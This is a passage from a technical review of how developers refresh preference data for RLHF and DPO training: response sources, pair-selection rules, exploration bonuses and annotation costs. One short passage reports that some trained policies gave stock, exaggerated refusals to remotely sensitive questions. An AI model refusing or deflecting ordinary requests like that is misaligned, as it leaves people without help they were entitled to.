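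REBEL, which trains the policy to match the size of the reward gap between two responses, got slightly worse after its third round. Kim and colleagues had predicted this. REBEL measures each update from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference policy. If every round fits the rewards exactly and the penalty $\beta$ stays constant, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

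This is the policy that a single round with a penalty of $\beta/k$ would have produced, so after five rounds the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is effectively a fifth as strong. The corrected version subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already learned, and it kept improving. A drop of 0.9 points on 805 instructions could be chance, but the algebra is a good reason to check which reference policy the penalty uses before attributing the drop to the data.

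A fixed reward model supplied the labels in all of Kim and colleagues' experiments, so they don't show what new human judgements would add.

### When a stronger model's responses do better

For a weak model, another model's responses can be better training data than its own. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model with little training beyond supervised fine-tuning, on preference pairs sampled either from the model itself or from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger open model. They labeled both sets with the same reward model. The model trained on Qwen's responses had a significantly higher win rate on AlpacaEval.

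The result reversed for models that had already been extensively instruction-tuned. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.1% with its own responses and 46.9% with Qwen's, while Gemma-2-9B reached 68.4% with its own and 65.8% with Qwen's. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the two sources tied. The choice of outside model also mattered a lot. With responses from Athene-70B, another large open model, Gemma-2-9B reached only 57.2%.

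Wang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between quality and distributional shift. The reward model scored Qwen's responses higher, but Gemma was unlikely to generate them. On a scale where text typical of the policy scores about 1, Gemma's own responses scored 0.91 and Qwen's 0.54. A well-trained model gives up little quality by learning from its own responses, but a weak model may have few good ones to learn from.

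In the remedy proposed by Wang and colleagues, Qwen writes the first few words of each response and the policy completes the rest. When asked to describe a specific event, for example, the policy refused on its own but gave a detailed account after the opening "A few years ago". With Gemma, four words or word-pieces from Qwen captured most of the difference in reward while leaving the text nearly as typical of the policy as before (0.90). The win rate rose to 71.9%. Some of that gain may come from tuning, since Wang and colleagues searched for the best training settings for their own method but used recommended settings for the on-policy baseline.

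*CroCo* (2026) reports a case where outside data did much worse. Tuning the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM across languages using responses from a 3-billion-parameter model produced gains of at most 1.7 points and often nothing, far less than using EuroLLM's own responses. The paper attributes the gap to the origin of the responses, not their quality. But the smaller model may have written worse responses, so the experiment is weak evidence against using responses from a stronger model.

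### The quality of the preferred response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps explain why a strong outside model can be so useful. In its experiments, each prompt had five responses of graded quality, and DPO trained on different pairs of them. Improving the preferred response from low quality to the best, while always rejecting the worst, raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% when the best response was always preferred and the rejected one changed.

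Replacing 10% of the off-policy data with on-policy rejected responses raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Replacing 20% brought no further gain in either case. A modest amount of fresh data thus helped considerably when the preferred responses were good, but it did not make up for poor ones.

When a refresh uses only on-policy responses and the policy's best response to a prompt is mediocre, the annotator can only mark a mediocre response as preferred. Sampling more responses per prompt helps somewhat, but taking the preferred response from a better source may help more.

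### Mixing the policy's responses with others

In the remaining two studies, a mixture beat either source alone. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model with supervised fine-tuning only. For each prompt, a larger model scored four responses from Tulu and four from other open models. The team compared on-policy pairs (both responses from Tulu), off-policy pairs (both from other models) and mixed pairs (one of each), and matched the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses across the three datasets. After one pass of DPO, the mixed pairs gave an average benchmark score 2.56 points higher than the on-policy pairs and 1.38 points higher than the off-policy pairs, so the off-policy pairs beat the on-policy pairs by about 1.2 points.

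The mixture worked only when the preferred response could come from either source. When every preferred response came from Tulu and every rejected one from another model, the average over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4. With the sources reversed, it fell to 15.9, below Tulu's score of 16.9 before any preference training. He and colleagues suggest that DPO learned superficial signs of which model had written a response. In the reversed case, DPO also kept lowering the probability of the model's own text.

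*What Matters in Data for DPO?* used the same starting model and a similar arrangement without any collapse. The preferred responses were the best available ones, and the rejected ones came from the policy. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 12.7% to 37.6%, close to the 35.8% that came from simply imitating the preferred responses. A likely reason for the difference is that the authors kept resampling the rejected responses as the policy changed. When $\beta$ is small, the part of the DPO update that lowers rejected responses is proportional to

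$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = 0,$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The average is zero because probabilities always add up to one, so lowering the probability of everything the policy writes, in proportion to how often it writes it, has no net effect. Only the pull towards the preferred responses remains. He and colleagues sampled their rejected responses once, from the starting model, and picked low-scoring ones, so the terms no longer cancel. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that always rejecting the policy's responses is most dangerous when those responses are old.

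Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, compared sources of preference data for the same Tulu model and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same number of pairs from each. Training on the policy's own responses and training on other models' responses gave win rates within about one point of each other. An equal mixture of the two was about 6 points better for Tulu and 3 points for Llama. Dropping the lower-scoring 60% of the other models' responses before mixing improved the result further.

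Greater variety alone does not explain the gain. Li and Khashabi also tried to get more varied responses from Llama itself, by making its sampling more random or by explicitly asking it for something different, but the extra variety came with worse responses. The win rate was 29.4% for the mixture and 26.9% for Llama with ordinary random sampling. It fell to 26.2% with the most random sampling and 21.4% with explicit requests.

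### Tasks with right answers

Li and Khashabi found a near-tie overall, but the results differed by task. When Llama was trained on its own responses rather than other models' responses, its win rate was 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations.

A plausible reason is that a model's own wrong solutions contain the mistakes it needs to stop making, while another model's solutions contain different mistakes. A creative writing prompt has many good responses, and other models can supply kinds of response that the policy rarely produces. The gaps for open-ended tasks are less certain than those for mathematics and coding. AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions, and if 100 of them were creative writing requests, a win rate of 30% would have a standard error of about 4.6 points.

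### One round is a weak test of refreshing

The 2025 comparisons that favoured other data used a single round of training, with the "on-policy" responses sampled from the starting model. They therefore show which data is best for beginning preference training, but not whether to sample again later, when the policy has moved away from the responses in the first batch.

| Experiment | Alternative to the policy's own responses | Times sampled | Result |
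|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Earlier models' responses | Repeatedly | Mixture with later data won |
| Kim and colleagues, chat | More passes over fixed data | Three | Fresh data ahead by 4.2 points |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-Base | Stronger model's responses | Once | Stronger model's responses won |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3 and Gemma-2-9B | Stronger model's responses | Once | Own responses ahead by 1.2 and 2.6 points |
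| He and colleagues | Other open models' responses | Once | Mixture won; own responses came last |
| Li and Khashabi | Other models' responses | Once | Near-tie; mixture won |

No experiment in the table compares several rounds of new human labels with an equal number of human labels on a stronger model's responses, the comparison that would be most useful to a developer with a labelling budget. The DPO experiments also used models of at most nine billion parameters, and much stronger open models were available. A laboratory training one of the strongest models has no better model to supply responses, so its realistic options are old data, human-written responses and its own new samples.

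### When to pay for a refresh

A refresh is most likely to be worthwhile when the existing comparisons come from the developer's own earlier policies and the current policy behaves differently. The developer can test this with a small pilot, by having annotators label about 400 pairs from the current policy and checking how often the existing reward model predicts their choices. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a 15-point fall in accuracy, like the one Nie and colleagues saw, would stand out. Such a fall is also much larger than the 7-point difference that Bai and colleagues attributed to better responses being harder to separate.

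If the model being fine-tuned rarely gives a good response, as may have been the case for Mistral-Base, it is better to start by collecting responses from a stronger model or from skilled writers. For mathematics and coding, there is a stronger case for using the model's own responses from the start.

The developer should plan at least two rounds of sampling, because in Kim and colleagues' chat experiment a single round did no better than repeated training on fixed data. The gains there shrank with each further round, from 7.9 points to 3.3 and then 2.3. If the second round adds almost nothing on a fair evaluation, a third is hard to justify.

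Where good outside responses are available, the safest default is to mix them with fresh ones, and equal parts is a reasonable starting ratio. Each source should supply both preferred and rejected responses. If one model's responses win nearly every comparison, DPO may learn which model wrote a response instead of which qualities annotators liked. The developer can check for this before training by counting how often each source wins.

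## Choosing which prompts and responses to compare

The simplest way to refresh preference data is to take recent prompts, sample two responses to each from the latest policy, and ask annotators to compare them. As training proceeds, however, the two responses become more alike, so a growing share of the labelling budget goes to pairs in which neither response is clearly better.

### How training reduces variety

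Preference training can make a policy almost always give the kind of response that annotators only slightly prefer. Suppose the reference policy answers requests for advice briefly half the time and at length the other half, and annotators prefer the brief answer in 56% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.23. With $\beta = 0.05$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective makes the brief answer $e^{0.23/0.05}$, or about 99, times as likely as the long one.

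The $2p(1-p)$ formula then gives only about 20 pairs in the 1,000 new ones that compare a brief answer with a long one. If the original 56% came from too few labels, or held only for some kinds of request, the new batch will contain little evidence to correct it.

At one stage, many of Bai and colleagues' policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending professional help to anyone who expressed displeasure. This happened partly because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply in sessions on harmful requests, so the data showed what to avoid but rarely what a thoughtful refusal looks like. More pairs from the same policies would mostly have compared one stock reply with another.

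### Ways to get more varied responses

Bai and colleagues addressed this problem by serving several snapshots at once, taken from different points in a training run and from different refresh rounds. In the example above, if an early snapshot still answers briefly half the time, pairing each of its responses with one from the latest policy makes half the pairs contrast the two styles. This takes no extra responses, but the developer has to keep several models running. The comparisons also show which snapshot people prefer. Bai and colleagues thought that the snapshots might improve diversity but did not measure the effect separately. However, an early snapshot may lose because its answers are worse in general, and the label is then weak evidence about length.

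Another option is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At temperature $T$, the model raises the probability of each possible next word to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a single early word decides between a brief and a long answer, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the chance of the more likely choice from 99% to about 95.5% and raises the share of contrasting pairs from 2% to 8.5%. But the setting affects every word. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake at each word becomes about 1 in 100, so the share of 200-word answers with at least one mistake rises from 18% to 86%. This fits Li and Khashabi's finding that more random sampling lowered the win rate. Kim and colleagues sampled their summaries at 0.9, slightly less random than the usual 1, and the policy still improved from round to round.

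Dong and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt, ranked them with a model, and paired the best with the worst. In the running example, eight samples include both styles 7.7% of the time, so generating eight responses instead of two yields almost four times as many contrasting pairs for the same number of labels. This gain depends on the ranking model scoring the two styles far enough apart to put them at opposite ends of the ranking.

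Evidence is mixed on whether best-against-worst pairs produce a better policy. Xie and colleagues trained a model using two responses per prompt and compared it with Dong and colleagues' final model, which used best-against-worst pairs and had the same starting model and prompts. Dong and colleagues' model scored higher on AlpacaEval (31.7% against 27.3%) but lower on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark (23.1% against 24.9%).

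Generating extra responses can also slow annotators down. For part of their data, Bai and colleagues usually generated 16 responses for each one they displayed. Crowdworkers pointed out that these conversations were slower, and the team raised their pay.

Generating responses from a large pool of different models takes the most compute. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated a response from each of 30 open models for every prompt and labelled two of those responses. For 60,000 prompts, that is 1.8 million responses, 15 times as many as generating only two per prompt.

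| Source of each pair | Responses generated per pair | Contrasting pairs in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 2 | 20 |
| Latest policy at temperature 1.5 | 2 | 85 |
| Latest policy and an early snapshot | 2 | 500 |
| Best against worst of eight | 8 | up to 77 |
| Pool of 30 models | 30 | depends on the models |

The counts come from the example of brief and long answers, but real responses vary in many ways at once. Still, the counts are a reason to try old snapshots first, since most developers already have them on disk.

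### Choosing the prompts

Varied responses are of limited use if the prompts are nearly all alike. Nie and colleagues had far more user traffic from their social chatbot than they could label, so they reduced it in three stages.

1. Strict filters remove conversations that raise privacy or safety problems.
2. A model with a billion parameters converts each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering procedure then groups the embeddings and discards prompts that lie very close to others. Without this step, a thousand users who open with the same greeting would create a thousand nearly identical labelling tasks.
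3. Quotas adjust the remaining mix. No character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, however popular it is, and at least 10% must be first turns, because first impressions matter to the product. The team also adjusts the shares of languages, regions, user intentions and conversation lengths, to match either the real traffic or a chosen target.

Setting the quotas means choosing how much weight to give the preferences of each character's users. If one character attracted 20% of the traffic, a 3% cap would give its users about a seventh of the weight they would have in a random sample. The cap would also make the policy less likely to adopt that character's manner in all its responses.

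Developers also want hard prompts, on which the current policy can still improve. A common method is to score the policy's responses with the reward model and choose the prompts with the lowest average score. When Nie and colleagues did this, role-play and romantic conversations were overrepresented by a factor of four. Those conversations tend to be long, and the reward model systematically scored responses in long conversations lower.

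This happens because comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A prompt's average score therefore includes an arbitrary offset, which can depend on length or style instead of difficulty.

Nie and colleagues switched to choosing prompts by the variance of the scores, which stays the same when an offset shifts all of a prompt's scores equally. Suppose four responses in a long role-play conversation score −3.1, −3.0, −3.0 and −2.9, while four responses to a short request score −1, 0, 1 and 2. Choosing by low average picks the role-play conversation, but its best and worst responses differ by only 0.2, so the best is predicted to be preferred to the worst just 55% of the time. Choosing by variance picks the short request, where the difference is 3 and the predicted preference is 95%.

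However, the variance rule can miss prompts on which the policy badly needs help. If the policy fails on a prompt every time, its responses may all score about equally badly. Nie and colleagues' recipe for choosing reinforcement-learning prompts accepts those with low scores as well as those with high variance, and they published no A/B test of the variance rule. When all the policy's responses to a prompt are bad, a better one has to come from outside the policy. Nie and colleagues' annotators could supply one by rewriting a poor response.

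Prompts can also pass on unwanted patterns, because the policy tends to imitate the style of earlier replies in a conversation. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that it could not reward them, but the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Since each refresh round draws on conversations with the previous policy, a quirk can persist across rounds even when nobody prefers it. The team now removes such patterns from the prompts before training.

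### Estimating which pairs are uncertain

When a prompt has several candidate responses, a reward model can help decide which two deserve a label. A single score is a poor guide, because the model gives a score even to a response unlike anything in its training data. An *ensemble* supplies the missing measure of uncertainty. It consists of several reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random weights. They tend to agree where the data are plentiful and to disagree where they are extrapolating. (Developers also use ensembles as a safeguard during policy training.)

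Training many full-size reward models would take a lot of compute, so Melikidze and colleagues attached a set of small networks to one shared language model whose weights stay fixed. None of the small networks can detect a distinction that the shared model fails to represent, so they may all give the same wrong score.

Suppose five networks score response B at 0.2, 1.2, 1.7, 2.2 and 3.2. The scores have a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Subtracting and adding one standard deviation gives a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.7. The table gives the corresponding figures for three other responses to the prompt.

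| Response | Mean score | Standard deviation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| D | −0.8 | 0.6 | −1.4 to −0.2 |

The DeltaUCB rule selects the pair of responses with the largest plausible gap, calculated by subtracting the bottom of one response's range from the top of the other's. This gap is 2.7 − (−1.4) = 4.1 for B over D and 3.6 for A over D, so B and D go to the annotator. A has a higher mean than B, but B's range extends higher.

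InfoMax, an older rule, selects the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. B wins against A 71% of the time at one extreme, where it leads by 0.9, and 18% at the other, where it trails by 1.5. That spread of 53 percentage points is the widest of any pair, so InfoMax selects A and B. The spread for B and D is only 27 points because B is likely to win across the whole range.

### What ActiveUltraFeedback found

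Melikidze and colleagues compared nine such rules on about 60,000 prompts. For each batch of prompts, the ensemble scored the 30 candidate responses, the rule picked two, and an AI judge rated both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average became the preferred one, and they retrained the ensemble on all the pairs collected so far. They then used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. Because no policy changed during data collection, the experiment tests how to choose pairs but not whether to refresh them.

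The table gives gains over the starting model in percentage points. The fine-tuning column averages four benchmarks, and the last column is accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points in the fine-tuning column and below 2 points in the last column as noise.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Responses judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
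|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best against worst of 30, as judged | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen 32B against Qwen 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax (outcome most in doubt) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling (two likely winners) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling (likely winner, likely loser) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB (largest plausible gap) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

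The Thompson rules choose responses by drawing a random plausible score for each one. The standard version makes two draws and picks the highest-scoring response in each, while the reverse version picks the highest-scoring response in one draw and the lowest-scoring in the other.

Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two rules that favor large gaps beat models trained on all 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. The advantage held on three other sets of prompts and for two alternatives to DPO. The saving in annotations was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 well-chosen pairs to match those trained on the original 60,000.

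The rule that pairs a large Qwen model with a tiny one uses no labels and simply assumes that the larger model's response is better. It gave the best result for DPO, so in this experiment much of DPO's benefit came from contrasting strong responses with weak ones rather than from the judge's knowledge. However, the same data produced by far the worst reward model, and the rule did much worse with the two alternatives to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety in data that always comes from the same two models.

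The one-sixth figure covers only annotations. The team generated all 30 responses to every prompt and, for the comparison, had the judge score them all in advance. The method therefore saves money when labels are expensive compared with computing, as when experts do the labelling. With a cheap AI judge, generating the responses could easily cost more than the labels saved.

If the stronger models write longer answers, pairs with large gaps will also differ in length, and the reward model may learn to reward length. Nie and colleagues guard against this by filtering their pairs on differences in length and in the number of emojis.

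### Large gaps or near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite. They favor labeling near-ties, pairs whose two responses have almost equal true scores. They study a fixed pool of prompts with two responses each, and they want a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair in the pool with high probability.

For that aim, the size of a gap is irrelevant once its sign is clear. In the worked example, the gap between B and D could be anything from 0.9 to 4.1. The estimate is imprecise, but B wins throughout the range, so a label would be wasted. The gap between A and B runs from −0.9 to 1.5. Because the range includes zero, the winner is still unknown. Zhao and Jun choose how often to label each pair so as to make the largest value of this ratio, over all pairs, as small as possible:

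$$\frac{\text{uncertainty in the estimated gap}}{|\text{true gap}|}$$

Older methods minimise only the numerator, so they use labels on wide ranges that are far from zero. The true gaps are unknown at the start, so a practical algorithm has to estimate them as labels arrive. Zhao and Jun report that their algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data.

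The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they have different aims. Zhao and Jun want to learn the order of particular pairs. Melikidze and colleagues want training data from which a policy can learn what good responses have in common, and they argue that large gaps give a less noisy signal. In their experiment, InfoMax also favoured pairs whose order was uncertain. It gave one of the worst results for DPO but did about as well as random selection for reward models.

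A simple case shows why near-ties teach little about general qualities. Suppose responses differ in one feature, such as the amount of relevant detail, and the reward model has to learn how much that feature is worth. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one label is proportional to

$$P(1-P)\,(\Delta\phi)^2,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the first response wins and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in the feature. The first factor is largest for a tie, but the second is then zero. The product peaks at a score gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A label on such a pair carries about seven times as much information as one on a pair with a gap of 0.5, and five times as much as one on a pair with a gap of 6, where the result is a foregone conclusion.

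Near-ties also take many labels to settle directly. With a gap of 2, three annotators are enough for a majority vote to pick the better response 95% of the time, but with a gap of 0.2 the vote would need about 270. Zhao and Jun's method needs far fewer because the model learns about each pair from labels on others with similar features. Giving the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses does a policy little harm anyway.

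Pairs of responses with a large predicted gap in quality are the better choice for early rounds, and for DPO in particular. Near-ties become more useful once the reward model reliably separates good responses from bad ones and is needed to rank the good ones, as when a developer generates many responses and keeps the best.

### Deliberate exploration

All these rules choose among responses that some model has already produced. A different approach is to train the policy itself to try unfamiliar responses. Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, pairs a response from the current policy with a response $\tilde{y}$ from the reference policy, collects a label, and adds one term to the DPO loss:

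$$\min_{\pi}\; \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\big(s(x_i, y_{w,i}) - s(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

The first sum is the *exploration bonus*, whose strength is set by $\alpha$. This sum decreases as the policy assigns less probability to the responses that the reference policy typically produces. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss over all comparisons so far, where $s$ is the policy's implied score.

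The DPO loss alone is the same for a policy that gives two equally liked responses 50% each and one that gives them 5% each and mostly gives a third, untested response. The bonus favors the second policy, because the logarithm of 0.05 (−3.0) is lower than the logarithm of 0.5 (−0.7), which makes its total loss lower. This drift is deliberate, because annotators will judge the untested response in the next round. If it is good, the policy has found a good new response, and if it is bad, the new labels push its probability back down. The last policy in a run isn't corrected this way, so XPO uses validation data to choose the best policy from all the rounds.

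Xie and colleagues proved that the number of labels XPO needs depends on the coverage that the best possible dataset would provide, rather than on how often the starting policy gives good responses. For a prompt with two possible responses, that coverage ratio is at most 2, even in the case where ordinary online DPO can take over 100,000 rounds. The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the new loss. Xie and colleagues expect this to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is also when the bonus matters most.

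Their experiment is inconclusive. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds on labels from another model. XPO was slightly behind iterative DPO after the first round and ahead after the third, with win rates of 29.4% to 27.3% on AlpacaEval and 27.2% to 24.9% on Arena-Hard. But repeating a run with a different random seed could change a win rate by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either lead. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, DPO's score fell from 77.8% to 72.9% between the first and third rounds, while XPO's stayed near 76%.

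Cen et al. and Zhang et al. independently proposed similar bonuses in the same month and also reported benefits. Foster et al.'s lower bound on the number of responses the model must generate applies to all of these methods.

Kim and colleagues object that most exploration methods require complicated and often impractical objectives, and that research on these methods does not explain why just switching to on-policy data helps so much. Their theorem requires a first batch large enough to include some good responses, so it is compatible with Xie and colleagues' counterexample. With batches of 1,000 pairs, ordinary sampling is enough if the policy gives a good answer 1% of the time, but if it does so only 0.01% of the time, the developer needs exploration or a better source of responses.

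As a compromise, Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that the developer computes before training. This distribution, called an *optimal design*, spreads the comparisons so that no response's predicted score is very uncertain. With this mixture, two rounds are enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. However, the computation runs over every possible response to every prompt, which is infeasible for text, and their experiments used plain on-policy sampling instead. A developer could approximate the idea by filling half of each batch with a fixed, varied set of responses from other models.

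### Unfamiliar responses and the people who judge them

Selecting uncertain responses tends to give annotators unfamiliar material, because an ensemble disagrees mostly about responses that resemble few earlier comparisons. The annotators, who made those earlier comparisons, are likely to have little practice judging such responses, and the developer wrote the instructions with the earlier comparisons in mind. An exploration bonus has a similar effect because it steers the policy away from its usual answers.

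Answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model are not always hard for people to judge. A nurse may easily judge a kind of medical answer that was missing from the model's training data. Xie and colleagues justify exploration by arguing that recognising a good new answer is usually easier than producing one, as with a mathematical proof or a computer program. This assumption is reasonable when someone can check the answer, but much weaker when an annotator has five minutes to read a long legal argument.

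Labelling errors also do more damage in sparse regions. Three wrong labels hardly matter among 500 similar comparisons, but among five they decide the result. Selecting pairs by uncertainty can then make the mistake permanent. The measured uncertainty reflects only how much the networks in the ensemble disagree, so it falls once they have all learned the same wrong answer, and the rule stops selecting similar pairs for labelling.

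No experiment described here measures how much more often annotators err on pairs selected by an uncertainty rule, but a developer can find out cheaply. Each batch should include some randomly chosen pairs, perhaps a fifth of the total, and a second annotator should label a sample from both groups without seeing the first label. If the two annotators agree much less often on the selected pairs, those pairs need more time, clearer instructions or an expert annotator. The comparison must account for how close the two responses in each pair are in quality, because people disagree more about near-ties even when they understand both responses well.

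## Collecting the judgements: who labels, what it costs and how often

Once the developer has chosen the pairs, the judgements usually come from paid annotators, an AI judge, or the recorded behaviour of people who use the product. These sources differ in price, speed, and what can go wrong.

### What a judgement costs

Most of the cost of a human label is the annotator's time, which depends on how much there is to read. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for its chat models in 14 weekly batches. The average response grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. At an ordinary reading speed, the time needed to read two responses therefore rose from one minute (about 240 words) to 1.6 minutes (about 390 words).

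Suppose that writing the prompt and making the choice takes another two minutes, and that the developer pays $30 an hour. A comparison then costs $1.50 in the first batch and $1.80 in the last. An AI judge would read the whole conversation, about 1,270 tokens in the last batch, and might write 500 tokens of reasoning. At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, its judgement costs about 2 cents. The wage and token prices are assumptions, and a developer should substitute current quotes. Expert labels cost far more than either, with a doctor who spends 20 minutes on a pair at $150 an hour costing $50.

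| Who judges | Illustrative price | Typical delay | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | $1.50 to $1.80 | Days to weeks | Near-ties and differences in taste |
| Specialists | $50 | Days to weeks | Differences of professional opinion |
| AI judge | 2 cents | Seconds | The judge's own consistent leanings |
| Users | Almost nothing | Seconds to hours | Reactions to things other than the response |

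Cheap labels can be poor value if the labellers often disagree with the developers. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with similar projects. Stiennon and colleagues reported 77% agreement for summaries. If the aim is to match the developers' judgements, establishing which of two kinds of answer is better takes between five and six times as many labels at 63% agreement as at 77%. The comparison is rough, because summaries may be easier to judge than open-ended conversations.

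Bai and colleagues picked workers who wrote well and held varied conversations with the model, on the theory that such people would also judge well. They did not screen workers by agreement. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the early data, so the reward model learned the tastes of a very small group. The team found it easier to motivate workers on Upwork to hold high-quality conversations because it could pay them by the hour. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, paid per task, were much faster and supplied about 80% of the comparisons.

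AI judges avoid the problems of hiring, but the choice of judge makes a large difference. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two judges evaluate the same trained model on AlpacaEval. An older version of GPT-4 gave it a win rate of 83%, and GPT-4o gave it 63%, though both ranked it far above the model it started from.

An AI judge's preferences may also differ from those of the annotators it replaces. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between paired responses that Meta's annotators had already labelled for helpfulness. GPT-4 matched the annotators' choice 58.6% of the time, while Meta's reward model, trained on labels from the same annotators, matched it 63.2% of the time. Judges have improved a lot since then, so the 58.6% is out of date, but the reward model still has the advantage of being trained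 on those annotators' earlier choices. Asking the same judge ten times doesn't help much, because its biases are the same each time.

### One label per pair or three

Nie and colleagues tested whether it is worth having several people judge the same pair. Three annotators independently labelled each pair in a sample from Meta's character chatbots. The team made three training sets: the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, every label including contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair. They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. A pointwise model scores each response separately, while a pairwise model compares both and picks one. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first against a single random label for each test pair and then on the test pairs where all three annotators agreed.

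| Training labels | Pointwise, single label | Pointwise, unanimous | Pairwise, single label | Pairwise, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.0 | 66.8 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| All labels | 58.9 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| One random label per pair | 60.2 | 71.0 | 60.7 | 72.5 |

The pointwise model seemed to have learned almost nothing when judged against single labels, but it had gained about 4 points on the unanimous pairs. The pairwise model gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels and 5 to 6 on unanimous pairs.

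Noise in the test labels explains much of this. If a single annotator agrees with the majority view 75% of the time, then correcting a reward model's answer on a pair raises its chance of matching that annotator from 25% to 75%, so a real improvement of 4 points shows up as 2. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a 2-point gain is easy to miss. Unanimous pairs are also easier than average, so accuracy on them overstates how well the model does on ordinary traffic.

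Training on one random label per pair worked as well as training on the unanimous set, at a third of the price. If annotators err independently and each matches the general view 75% of the time, all three agree on only 44% of pairs, so each unanimous pair takes nearly seven labels on average. Nie and colleagues warn that they studied how engaging a reply is, which is a matter of taste, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Except for such tasks, a developer should buy one label for each training pair and save triple labelling for a test set.

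### Labels get harder as the policy improves

Meta's annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred one response, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Touvron and colleagues report that the share of near-ties rose dramatically over the 14 batches, while the share of clear preferences fell. They attribute this to the models improving, so that annotators increasingly had to choose between two equally good responses. The prompts may explain some of the change, since Meta asked annotators to start with simple requests and move on to more complex ones, and later conversations were longer.

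The reward model is also less accurate when two responses are close in quality. The final helpfulness model predicted 80.7% of the choices that annotators had called significantly better, 67.5% of those they called better, 60.9% of those they called slightly better, and 54.7% of the rest, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Annotators also agreed with each other less on similar responses.

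The drop from 74% to 70% to 67% that Bai and colleagues measured, as they moved from the initial models to rejection sampling to the online policies, fits the same pattern. It can be turned into a number of labels. If annotators prefer one kind of answer to another with probability $p$, the number of comparisons needed to be 95% confident of the direction is roughly

$$n \approx 1.96^2 \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2}.$$

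Taking the three accuracies as values of $p$ gives 13, 20 and 29 comparisons. A typical question about the online policies' responses would thus take more than twice as many labels to settle as one about the initial models' responses.

The cost of each usable label also rises. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison for which the worker had chosen the weakest preference on the scale, even though these comparisons had already been labelled. Suppose such pairs make up 10% of the first batch and 40% of the last, and each comparison costs $1.50 in the first batch and $1.80 in the last, as before. The cost of a usable comparison then rises from $1.67 to $3.00, and the cost of settling one question rises from about $22 to about $87.

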